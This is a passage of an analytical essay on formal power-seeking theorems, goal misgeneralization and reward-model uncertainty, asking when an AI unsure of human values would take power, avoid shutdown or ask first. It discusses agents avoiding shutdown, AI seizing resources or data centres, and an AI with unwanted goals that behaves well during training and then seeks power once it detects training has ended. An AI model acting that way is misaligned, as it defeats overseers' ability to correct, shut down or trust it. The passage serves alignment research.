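Tarsney suggests that survival is roughly a case of inclusion. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could get nearly the same one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power come closer to interiority, since they can help with almost any aim. Free information is another case of inclusion, because an agent that hears an answer can still act as if it hadn't. By this definition, asking people what they want is a way to gain power. This helps explain why an uncertain AI may both take resources without asking and want to ask what to do with them.

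These results also apply to an AI that is uncertain about human values. If the AI will learn nothing more, it can compare X and Y by its mean utility across the value hypotheses. Inclusion makes X at least as good as Y by that measure, as it does for any utility function. Interiority makes X strictly better unless the differences in utility between outcomes cancel out in the average, as they do when the AI's beliefs are symmetric.

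If the AI will learn the true utility function after it chooses between X and Y, cancellation is no longer a problem. The advantage of X is

p₁[u₁(X) − u₁(Y)] + p₂[u₂(X) − u₂(Y)] + …

where uₖ(X) is the most the agent could achieve from X under hypothesis k. By inclusion, no term is negative. By interiority, every term with a positive probability is positive, provided no hypothesis is indifferent to everything. The AI doesn't need symmetric beliefs, and asking before it chooses X is worth nothing.

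### Power that only some goals favour

Relabelling outcomes removes this guarantee. In Tarsney's example, the option with less power gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The option with more power lets the agent choose later between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the first option's only lottery into the first of these two. Yet an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second should take the option with less power, and an agent with the opposite preference should take the one with more. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is no more likely to choose the option with more power than the one with less.

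Suppose an AI thinks that people value only the first outcome or only the second, and will learn which after it chooses. If the two are equally likely, the option with less power is worth 5/12 and the one with more power is worth 1/2. An answer before the choice would raise the expected value to 7/12, so asking first is worth 1/12. If the AI is more than 2/3 confident that people value the first outcome, it should choose the option with less power even without asking. Its beliefs are then no longer symmetric, and Tarsney's weak convergence result doesn't apply to them.

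Tarsney restores strict convergence by requiring the relabelled copy to lie entirely in the interior of X's lotteries. Even then, the result isn't absolute. For example, an agent has no use for the power to choose between two outcomes if it would prefer either of two others that it can get only by giving up that choice.

Tarsney accepts that agents will rarely if ever face a choice between situations that the stronger relations, inclusion and interiority, can rank, because most actions close off something that others leave open. Gallow also argues, in *Instrumental Divergence*, that it is trivial to show that power is useful when gaining it requires no sacrifice. Free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but we shouldn't expect AIs to collect them. Tarsney replies that we can also learn something from the results about power that does require a sacrifice, because any agent that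 isn't indifferent to everything will accept some small risk to reach a situation that has more power by interiority.

However, how much risk an AI should accept to gain power depends on its goal, so an AI uncertain about its goal has a reason to ask. Suppose gaining power is worth 10 under one hypothesis and 1 under another, with equal probabilities. An attempt has a 20% chance of failing, and failure is worth −20. On average, the attempt is worth 4 under the first hypothesis and −3.2 under the second, so it is worthwhile only under the first, even though power is valuable under both. An AI that can't ask should try, because the overall average is 0.4. If it can ask first, it will try only under the first hypothesis and can expect 2, so the answer is worth 1.6.

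The value hypotheses can also disagree about which kind of power is worth having. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can always match what random agents are likely to choose. The proof relies on a choice between two abilities. With ten outcomes, the agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 3/12 and leave the others at 1/12 each.

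| What people value | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding one bad outcome (worth 0, all others worth 1) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Reaching one good outcome (worth 1, all others worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Symmetry doesn't help here, because both rows are compatible with complete ignorance about which outcome is special. If an AI thinks the two rows are equally likely, and will find out which outcome is special after it chooses, asking first which row is right is worth about 0.04. Tarsney calls the goals in the first row easy to please and those in the second hard to please. An AI that is unsure whether people mostly want to avoid a disaster or to reach a rare and wonderful future doesn't know which powers to gather.

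These disagreements fade if the AI can get enough power. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected-utility maximiser can do better than that. Nearly absolute power is almost as good, which limits the value of asking first. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 under every hypothesis, and the AI could use its power to bring about any outcome it chose with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If it will know what people want by the time it uses that power, its regret from having taken it is at most ε under any hypothesis. Asking first is therefore worth at most ε, or 0.01 if the AI would have a 99% chance of getting any outcome it chose.

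Tarsney adds that an agent may still decline near-absolute power if its prospects without it are already very good, or if the downsides of seeking it are too great. In a world where many people and AIs hold each other in check, perhaps nobody would have a realistic chance of gaining that much power, and the results would then predict little.

### If the outcome includes how the AI gained power

Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Most people would see a difference between one friend suggesting the toppings and one friend grabbing the phone to order, even if the same pizza arrived.

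Inclusion and interiority leave out such differences if they describe only the pizza. Suppose an AI could build a hospital with donated or seized money. If "the hospital exists" is a single outcome, seizing a large sum can leave the AI with every option it had before, and more. But if an outcome includes its history, a hospital built with seized money is a different outcome from one built with donated money. After the seizure, the AI can reach only outcomes in which it seized the money, so the situation after the seizure doesn't include the one before it. The AI also can't have absolute power in the strict sense, because no amount of power would let it bring about a world in which it had never seized anything.

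Gallow calls a decision a "small world" decision if different choices could lead to the same outcome, and a "grand world" decision if every outcome includes the choice that led to it. In a grand world decision, each act is the best one for infinitely many sets of desires. An agent has such desires if, for example, it assigns one value to every world in which it performs the act and a lower value to every other world. Gallow thinks grand world decisions are the relevant ones for judging the risk from AI, since real agents may care about which acts they perform.

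So once outcomes include their history, a seizure of power can't be best for every goal. The only comparisons left are those that relabel outcomes, and they need a symmetric distribution. Even then, they can favour odd choices. Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires is more likely to make a choice that could lead to more choices later, but that this isn't the same as seeking power or trying to survive. For example, an agent might have to choose between staying safe, which ends the game, and playing Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. If the agent settles on a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, random desires favour playing, all else being equal, because many more plans begin with roulette than with safety.

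Tarsney accepts that agents averse to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence. But Tarsney suggests that an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be averse to seeking power as attracted to it, so the weaker kinds of convergence may survive. This symmetry is a fair assumption for an observer with no evidence. For an AI that knows anything about people to share it, the AI would have to believe that they are as likely to enjoy having their money seized as to resent it, and it is hard to see what evidence would support that. Whether learned beliefs are symmetric in this way is an empirical question.

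### How much weight an objection needs

Asking has some value if the AI assigns positive probability both to a hypothesis under which taking power is better and to one under which leaving it alone is better. How much value depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability.

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 99% chance that gaining some power would be worth 1 to people, and a 1% chance that it would be worth −1,000 because they would strongly object. Leaving the power alone is worth 0. Taking it without asking has an expected value of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the AI would do better to leave it alone. If the AI asks first and gets a reliable answer, it can take the power only if people approve, which has an expected value of 0.99.

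| Value if people object (probability 1%) | Act without asking | Leave the power alone | Ask first | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| −50 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

In both rows, taking the power is best with probability 0.99. An AI that went by the majority would take it in either case and see no need to ask. An AI that went by the mean would choose differently in the two rows.

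The second row is the more worrying one. The AI would gain 0.50 by asking, but it should take the power without asking if nobody is available to answer or if asking would reduce its payoff by more than 0.50. In general, let q be the probability that people object and L the loss if they do. The value of asking is qL or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. If q is 1% and the AI can't ask, it takes the power whenever L is below 99. If the probability of an objection were one in a million and the loss were still 50, asking would be worth only 0.00005. That is above zero, but asking almost any real question would reduce the payoff by more.

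The answer must also be reliable, especially when the possible harm is large. Suppose people always approve when they have no objection, but when they object, the AI has a 20% chance of hearing approval anyway, perhaps because it asked the wrong person. In the second row, asking is still worth 0.40. In the first, the AI shouldn't take the power even after hearing a yes, because the remaining chance of losing 1,000 outweighs the gain. It would leave the power alone whatever it heard, so by De Lara and Gossner's condition the answer is worth nothing. Asking is worth something in that row only if the chance of hearing an objection as approval is below 9.9%.

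Philosophers have debated whether to go by the majority or the mean when we are unsure which moral theory is right. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* criticises the rule of following the theory one finds most probable. Over a sequence of choices, this rule can recommend options that have lower expected moral value according to every theory the person gives any credence to. Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024) discusses the opposite problem with maximising the mean, which is that a very improbable theory can dominate the decision, as an unlikely hypothesis did in the attic case.

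The AI's caution in the first row of the table comes from this feature of the mean, which can also produce recklessness. If the signs are reversed, the AI is 99% confident that taking the power would be worth −1 and gives a 1% probability to its being worth 1,000, so the mean is 9.01 in favour of taking it. An AI that can't ask would take the power while almost certain that people didn't want it to. Asking first would again add 0.99, since the AI could then leave the power alone in the 99 cases out of 100 where taking it does harm.

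## Do beliefs learned from training data keep the symmetry the theorems need?

An AI that has learned from people won't have symmetric beliefs about everything, but its evidence covers only some situations. The theorems could still apply to its beliefs about situations it has never met, which may include its first real chance to gain power. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves a result of this kind, which is the closest formal link between the power-seeking theorems and learning.

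### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of an environment into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A reward function is *training-compatible* if the trained agent's action in every visited state has the highest expected reward under that function. They assume the agent has learned one of these reward functions.

Suppose the household robot learned only in its owner's house, and someone then moves it to a warehouse from which it can't return. It can switch itself off or go to any of n storage bays and stay there. It has never seen a bay, and nobody ever switched it off in the house. A reward function that fits its training has to give sensible values to the kitchen and the study. But the values the function gives to the bays and to being off didn't affect anything the robot did in the house, so we can swap them and the function will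 still fit the training equally well.

Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-1 theorem needs free swaps like these. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for being off with the reward for one of the bays. In their model, the robot collects the reward for being off only once, but it can collect a bay's reward at every step. Let V be the discounted number of visits it can make to a bay. For a bay it can enter on the next step, V is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. If switching off is optimal, then

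reward for being off ≥ V × reward for the bay.

Since V is greater than 1, being off has the larger reward. After the swap, staying in the bay is worth V times the larger reward and switching off is worth the smaller one, so the robot stays on. Each of the n bays provides a different swap, so for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n favour staying on. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the robot to avoid shutdown, or about 91% with ten bays.

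More states count towards n when the agent is more patient. A bay that takes ten steps to reach counts only if γ is above about 0.82, because otherwise V is less than 1.

### What the proof assumes

Krakovna and Kramar describe most of the following as simplifying assumptions and ask for research that relaxes them. The others are part of how they set up the shutdown choice.

| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
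|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal, in the form of a reward function, and acts optimally for it | Lets a result about reward functions predict behaviour |
| Training picks the goal uniformly at random from the compatible ones | Turns a share of goals into a probability |
| The agent never visited the shutdown state in training | Leaves the reward for shutdown free to swap |
| No path leads from the new situation back to any training state | Leaves the rewards of all the states ahead free to swap |
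| The shutdown action always works, and shutdown pays only once | Makes shutdown worth less than a state the agent can keep revisiting |
| No reward is negative | Means that staying on never costs the agent anything |
| The discount rate is high enough | Makes V greater than 1 for at least one state |
| There are finitely many states and actions | Makes the goals in each orbit countable |

The free swaps also depend on a condition that isn't in this list, because the rewards of unvisited states are completely free only if the agent couldn't have reached those states during training. Suppose the house has a cellar, and the trained robot always walks past its door. This behaviour is evidence about the cellar's reward, because going in would have been better if the cellar had an enormous value. A warehouse in another town meets the condition, but a computer that the agent could have broken into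 during training doesn't.

How often the robot stays on depends heavily on how the model treats shutdown. Suppose there is one bay, γ is 0.99, and the rewards for the bay and for being off are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that the robot stays on for at least half of the reward functions. It actually stays on for 99.5% of them, because the reward for being off comes only once, so it must be at least 100 times the bay's for the robot to switch off. If that reward came at every step, as it does in Turner and colleagues' model, the figure would be 50%. It would also be 50% if the reward came only once but both rewards ranged from −1 to 1, because the robot would then switch off to escape a bay with a negative reward.

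The same convention changes the result on the agent reading. A robot that spreads its beliefs evenly over all the compatible goals assigns the same mean reward to being off as to each bay. In Turner and colleagues' model, this robot is indifferent unless it expects to learn more. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, a mean reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5 if the robot switches off and about 50 if it stays in a bay, so it stays on even if it expects to learn nothing.

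Whether it is realistic to require that no path leads back to training depends on what counts as a state. If a state includes the date, no agent ever returns to a training state, and everything it meets after training is new. But if the robot's rewards for these new states were drawn uniformly at random, it would be as likely to smash the plates tomorrow as to wash them. Trained agents don't behave like this, so training must favour reward functions that treat new states like the old states they resemble.

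The proof would still work with a non-uniform draw if swapping the rewards of unvisited states left the probabilities unchanged. But a draw that favors treating similar states alike doesn't meet this condition.

### Two goals that fit the same data

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

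Krakovna and Kramar use this game as their example of a training-compatible set, since "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit the training. Suppose touching the coin gives a reward of *a* and reaching the end gives a reward of *b*. In training the agent always does both and receives 10, so it can learn that *a* + *b* = 10 but not the value of either one. Under Bayes' rule, if two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. A Bayesian agent that started with equal confidence in the two goals would still have equal confidence after a million levels. Its beliefs about the reward for a coin in the middle of a level would come entirely from its prior.

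Many stranger reward functions also fit the training. One that rewards jumping into lava whenever the coin is in the middle would fit, because the agent never saw such a level. If every state can have its own reward, functions like this vastly outnumber the simple ones, and a uniform draw would almost always pick one of them. Langosco and colleagues' agents did not behave as if their goals came from such a draw. They showed the same behaviour across training runs with different random seeds. In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. So CoinRun supports the claim that more than one goal survives training, but it is evidence against the uniform draw.

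Langosco and colleagues' experiment also raises doubts about whether an agent learns a single goal. Their networks had one part that chose actions and another that predicted future reward, and the two parts learned different stand-ins for the coin.

A little variety in training can be enough to separate the goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20%. Agents in mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese in or near one corner, and they kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

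The learning method matters too. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of new levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. Another agent, ACE, kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there, and it went back for the coin in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck. An agent with an explicit posterior could similarly keep both hypotheses and either collect the coin before going to the end or ask people which of the two they wanted.

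### When old and new states share features

A reward function can carry over to new states if it scores them by *features*, properties that old and new states have in common. Suppose the robot's reward is

reward = (task weight × amount of the task done) + (harm weight × amount of harm done)

In the house, the robot learns a task weight of +1 and a harm weight of −5. In the warehouse, being off scores 0 on both features. Each of the n bays scores 1 on both, perhaps because the robot can only do its job by taking the bay from someone who needs it. Every bay is then worth 1 − 5 = −4 and being off is worth 0, so the robot switches itself off however many bays there are.

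The swaps that Krakovna and Kramar use are no longer available. Swapping the rewards of one bay and the off state would make that bay worth more than the other bays, which no choice of weights can do because all the bays have the same features. We could swap the two weights instead, but each bay would still be worth −5 + 1 = −4. Even if the robot's beliefs about the weights were symmetric around zero, staying on would be best with probability one half, however many bays there are.

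The bays' reward of −4 also breaks the assumption that no reward is negative. Adding 4 to every reward fixes this, making being off worth 4 and each bay worth 0, and the robot still switches off. So the failure of the swaps doesn't depend on negative rewards. If we add 5 instead, being off is worth 5 and each bay is worth 1. When the robot receives the shutdown reward only once and γ is 0.99, staying in a bay is then worth about 100 in total, so the robot stays on. If it received the shutdown reward at every step, adding the same constant to every reward wouldn't change its choice.

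Having more options matters again if the bays differ. Suppose the weights stay the same, but each bay's task and harm scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A bay is better than being off if its task score is more than five times its harm score, which happens with probability 1/10. The chance that at least one of n bays is better than being off is therefore 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Number of bays | Smallest share of goals that favour staying on, with free swaps | Chance that staying on is best, identical bays | Chance that staying on is best, varied bays |
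|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 10 | 91% | 0% | 65% |
| 50 | 98% | 0% | 99.5% |

The second column is a share of possible goals. The last two columns keep the robot's goal fixed, and the last one varies the warehouse's contents. With 50 varied bays, the robot almost certainly stays on, but it never picks a bay with a harm score above 0.2. It avoids shutdown because it has found a useful task that it scores as nearly harmless. Whether people should worry depends on how well its harm score matches what they object to.

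### What training leaves out

The robot in this example had the right features and a large weight on harm, but training may provide neither. An AI in training rarely has a real chance to seize power, so it may get little evidence about how much people would object.

Suppose the robot knows the task weight is +1, and thinks the harm weight has a 10% chance of being −5 and a 90% chance of being 0. If nothing it did in the house caused any harm, its evidence fits both hypotheses equally well, so these probabilities don't change. The table shows how it would judge bays that score 1 on both features.

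| What happened in training | Probability that the harm weight is −5 | Mean reward of each bay | Choice without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm ever occurred | 0.1 | 0.5 | Stay on |
| People reliably corrected a harmful act | 1 | −4 | Switch off |
| People approved harmful acts because they didn't notice the harm | Close to 0 | Close to 1 | Stay on |

In the first row, the robot would switch off only if the probability were above 0.2. A perfect answer about the harm weight would be worth 0.4, so the robot has a reason to ask before taking a bay. In the last row, it has almost no reason to ask, because its training has misled it. The designers' good intentions change these numbers only if they affect the evidence or the prior. The robot can treat its designers' choices as evidence of what they meant, as in *Inverse Reward Design*, but those choices give it little evidence about kinds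 of situations the designers never considered.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents without an explicit posterior. They consider a true goal and a *proxy*, a different goal that usually leads to the same behaviour in training. Let α be the proportion of training situations in which pursuing the proxy can score badly on the true goal. The other situations give no signal against the proxy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training finds a policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment.

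For example, suppose 1% of training situations separate the goals and training gets within 0.01 of the best average score. If 90% of situations after deployment separate them, each by more than 0.5, the agent can lose over 0.45 on average. The theorem shows only that this loss is possible, not that training will produce an agent that pursues the proxy. Langosco and colleagues' results suggest that even rare examples that separate the goals can help a lot.

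Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on situations chosen by an adversary, which looks for those where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. An agent that ignores the cheese and heads for the corner would then face mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The researchers prove that if training gets within ε of the best result against a perfect adversary, the agent falls short by at most ε under any mix of the available situations. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than standard training but sometimes still produced agents that pursued the proxy.

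This guarantee assumes that the adversary can create the situations that matter and that the reward in them is reliable. Developers can simulate an unguarded data centre, but they can't let an AI take over a real one to see what it does. They also have to decide correctly which of the AI's actions in the simulation to reward.

Training can also give weight to the wrong features. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that many real tasks require resources, so training may keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. Langosco and colleagues showed this on a small scale in a game where an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though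 the extra keys were useless.

Suppose the robot in the warehouse has also learned a weight of +0.1 for each unit of resources it controls. In the house it never controlled more than five units, so this added at most 0.5 to the reward and no one noticed. If a bay contains 50 units, controlling them adds 5 and raises the bay's value from −4 to +1. The robot then stays on even though it has learned the right weight for harm. Learning from features has broken the symmetry here, but in favour of gaining power.

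### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. One answer is that the permutations represent agents that slightly different training would have produced. On this view, an agent that seeks shutdown turned out that way by luck. Thorstad replies with an example in which he can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If these values were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, but he doesn't think a different upbringing could easily have given him the swapped values.

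Adding more crimes doesn't change this. Suppose he could also blackmail the old lady, at −150, or murder her, at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, 18 make a crime the best option. By the counting argument, each additional crime makes him less likely to be someone who helps. Thorstad thinks the number of bad options has almost no effect on his chance of becoming someone who would choose one.

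Thorstad observes that Turner and colleagues don't model how agents learn their values. Krakovna and Kramar do model training, but they give every state its own reward, so training doesn't constrain what the agent values in states it hasn't visited. An agent like this that had spent a lifetime helping old ladies at home might rob the first one it met abroad, because an old lady on an unfamiliar street is an unvisited state. People generalise better because they recognise that the two situations are alike in the ways that matter.

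Shared features also help resolve Thorstad's Dreamland example, in which a large network of harmless states replaces shutdown. If every dream state scores 0 on both task and harm, each is worth the same as being off, so adding more of them changes nothing.

How far this supports Thorstad depends on which features an AI learns and how it weights them. He doubts that goals will misgeneralise badly in language models, which train on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused, giving moral reasons. He adds that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and leave the chests closed.

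Ngo and colleagues dispute the inference that a model that understands what its developers want will be motivated to do it. A model may have that understanding, but it doesn't choose its own goals. Training favours goals that score well and are simple for the network to represent, whether or not they are desirable. A model's answer about tumours shows that it can recognise harm. This is evidence that it has the relevant feature, but weaker evidence about how much weight harm will have when the model acts.

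This reply is less damaging for an AI that acts on an explicit posterior about what people want. Such an AI has a reason to use everything it knows about people's objections, because they are evidence about its own objective. If it has read thousands of accounts of people resenting theft and coercion, it doesn't need to steal from people or coerce them to learn that they object. But its designers must still make it treat those accounts as evidence about value, and it must consider hypotheses in which people object to how it gains power.

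Ngo and colleagues also give a reason why some agents might treat the period after training as a new situation. An AI with unwanted goals could behave well while it expects people to correct it, then seek power once it detects that training is over. They found that GPT-4 could distinguish, with 100% accuracy, between news articles that might have been in its training data and those that couldn't have been. So "training has ended" can be a feature. A rule that depends on this feature is simple, unlike a separate random reward for every new state, and no amount of ordinary training data would distinguish it from a rule that ignores the feature.

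### Random desires, options and power

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent whose desires were drawn at random. Every possible world has the same expected value in the draw, and values above that average are as likely as values equally far below it. The values of different worlds are also independent, so learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the rest. Under these conditions, for any two one-off acts with different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other.

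Some biases appear when there are more than two acts or when the agent makes a series of choices. One is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the values of outcomes are normally distributed and an agent can choose between three acts. One act has a guaranteed outcome, and the other two each have four equally likely outcomes, with no outcomes shared between acts. The act with the guaranteed outcome is best about 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30%. Averaging over four outcomes brings an act's expected value closer to the middle, so it is less often the highest.

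Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, in addition to the one towards having more choices later. None of these biases amounts to a general tendency to gather resources or improve one's own abilities. An agent that disempowered people might even face fewer choices afterwards, because other agents tend to create decisions for it to make. Plans for gaining power can also leave a lot to chance, since their success may depend on how people respond. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said the biases towards certainty and towards later choices pull in opposite directions on such plans, and had no idea which would be stronger in the case under discussion.

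Learning removes the independence that these results assume. If the robot learns that people resented losing one bay, it should expect them to resent losing the next, so ten bays give it little more reason to stay on than one does. Learning can also favour staying on. If people approved every time the robot took over more space in the house, it will expect them to approve in the warehouse too, and a single bay will be enough to keep it from switching itself off.

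## What do value models learned from human data say about power in practice?

The household robot has a list of value hypotheses and a probability for each. Most deployed AI systems hold no explicit posterior of this kind. Their developers usually represent people's preferences with a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer to a prompt a single score. The network learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, usually on the Bradley–Terry assumption that

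probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ = 1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y)))

where r is the score. If one answer leads by 1, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3, 95% of the time. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly.

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for adding uncertainty to reward models, points out that the standard approach makes a single estimate of each score and ignores how little data may support it. Standard training also loses information about the strength of a preference. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), it gives a preference of 0.51 the same label as one of 0.99.

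### Substitutes for a posterior

The most common substitute is an *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained with different random seeds. We can treat each model as a hypothesis about human values and the spread of the models' scores as the uncertainty. To save computing power, many researchers train one large network and attach several small output layers, or heads, to it.

A Bayesian reward model instead keeps a probability distribution over some of the network's weights. In the simplest design in *RewardUQ*, the network turns each answer into a list of features z, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights start out independent and normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ. After training, the standard deviation of an answer's reward is approximately

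u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + the sum over comparisons of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and I is the identity matrix. H depends on these features only through their differences, so a comparison provides no information about a feature that has the same value in both answers.

Suppose one feature is whether an AI takes control of something, and λ is 1. If no pair of answers differs on this feature, its weight keeps a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 100 pairs differ by 1 on this feature and on nothing else, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1. Suppose also that taking control has other benefits worth 0.5. In the first case, taking control has a mean value of 0.5, so an AI that can't ask people would do it, but learning the exact weight would be worth about 0.20. In the second case, if the weight's mean is still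 0, learning it exactly is worth practically nothing, as it should be, because the data already contain people's judgments about taking control.

A Bayesian head can therefore stay uncertain about power when its training data contain no evidence about power. But it can be uncertain only about features that the underlying network provides. If the network doesn't distinguish taking control from completing a task, the head will treat praise for completed tasks as evidence about both.

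*RewardUQ* found no consistently best method. The starting network mattered more, and methods that kept this network fixed did much better if it was already a reward model. Developers mostly use the resulting uncertainty during training, to penalise doubtful answers or choose which comparisons to send to people. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to an AI that can ask, because its model infers a posterior from a few examples supplied when someone uses it.

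*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) also computes an explicit posterior over reward functions, but uses it to infer which objectives could explain a language model's behaviour. It treats a wide posterior as a sign that many objectives fit. The uncertainty is the auditor's, so this is the observer reading, whereas a Bayesian reward model trained on people's choices is closer to the agent reading.

### What human data leave open

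More data won't always narrow a posterior, because different reward functions can produce the same human choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function each kind of data would fail to reveal, even in unlimited amounts. In the paper's model, a reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state.

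One such change is *potential shaping*, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole path, the additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which the agent can't affect. Under a given hypothesis, every option's value therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy and the value of asking stay the same.

This cancellation is easy to lose. Suppose the household robot's owner wants it to switch off at its charging dock, and Φ is 1 beside the dock and 0 in the hallway. At γ = 0.99, stepping towards the dock adds 0.99 and stepping back subtracts 1, so pacing gains nothing after discounting. If the robot instead gets 1 for each step forward and loses nothing for stepping back, pacing forever earns a discounted total of about 50. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that mistakes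 progress towards shutdown for something good in itself, and so has a reason to stay on and keep collecting the reward.

Other changes matter even without such a mistake. Suppose the robot can request access to a locked room, and in training it gets in half the time. Under hypothesis A, getting in is worth −10 and being turned away is worth 10. Under hypothesis B, these values are reversed. The request is worth 0 on average under both hypotheses, so demonstrations of when to make it can't distinguish between them. If the robot later becomes able to get in nine times out of ten, the request is worth −8 under A and 8 under B.

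The numbers are artificial, but Skalse and colleagues prove a general result. For any data source with this ambiguity, if an action's chances of leading to each outcome have changed, the learned reward for that action can take any value. Gaining power often changes those chances. The problem disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and action, as they do for the robot elsewhere.

| Change to the reward function | Data that can't reveal it | Effect on choices about power |
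|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Demonstrations | None |
| Moving reward between possible results of the same action | Demonstrations | Can reverse a choice if the chances of those results change |
| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number | Error-free comparisons | None for a single hypothesis, but can change the choice of an agent that averages several |
| Changing rewards for transitions the agent could never reach in training | Demonstrations, or comparisons of whole paths from its usual starting points | Can reverse a choice if those transitions become reachable |

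The third row is why the attic threshold could move from 0.4 to 0.87 after a change of units. Human error can help here, because people who make more mistakes between close options than between distant ones reveal how far apart the options are. But this works only if we know how error-prone they are, since halving every reward while doubling people's consistency would produce the same choices.

The last row includes the freedom that Krakovna and Kramar's training-compatible goals rely on, but some kinds of human data could remove it. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of every possible path fragment, including ones the agent couldn't have reached, determine the reward of every possible transition. People can compare descriptions of an AI seizing a data centre even if no AI has done so. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a correct model of people's errors, but it suggests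 that much of the ambiguity about power comes from which questions people have answered.

### Do ensemble members disagree where they are wrong?

An ensemble is useful as a posterior only if its members disagree when they may be mistaken. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with language models of three sizes. At each size, they pretrained five models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task.

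On familiar data, these reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones for summarisation averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries or assistant replies was best. Combining models into an ensemble helped, especially when they differed in pretraining. Summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members differed in pretraining.

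The models in an ensemble still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, about 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length in one task, while in another that rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the models in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so averaging didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from their training data, where the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

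More recent work has found shared errors in language models that act as judges. These aren't reward-model ensembles, but developers use them for similar purposes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

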